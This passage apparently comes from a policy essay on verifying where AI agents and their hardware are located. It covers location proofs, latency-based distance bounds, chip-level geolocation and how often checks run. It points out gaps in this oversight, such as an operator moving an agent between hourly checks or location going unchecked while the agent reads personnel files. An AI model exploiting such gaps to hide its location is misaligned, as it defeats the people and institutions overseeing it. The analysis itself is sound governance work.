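The proof would still disclose when the machine answered, and a daily answer from a phone would show each trip abroad. Proofs for several zones could also narrow down the machine's position. If it proved to one company that it was in Germany and to another that it was within 50 km of Strasbourg, anyone who saw both answers would know roughly where it was. If it used the same key each time, the companies could easily match their records, so it would need a separate credential for each company. The proof would also be no more reliable than the sensor that measured the location.

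Reply delays are harder to hide, because any server that measures them can calculate the host's maximum distance. An independent verifier could take the measurements and report only "inside" or "outside" to the bank, but the verifier would then hold the sensitive records. Scher and Thiergart note that checks built into chips could reveal only a general location, which would be enough for a country-level rule if the machine were far from a border.

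How often the agent's location is checked matters as much as how precisely. Hourly checks would create 8,760 records a year and leave the operator up to an hour to move the agent unnoticed. The bank could instead ask for proof of location only when the agent requested a payment. If the manufacturer ordered sensors twice a week, this would create about 100 records a year, but nobody would check where the agent was while it read the personnel files.
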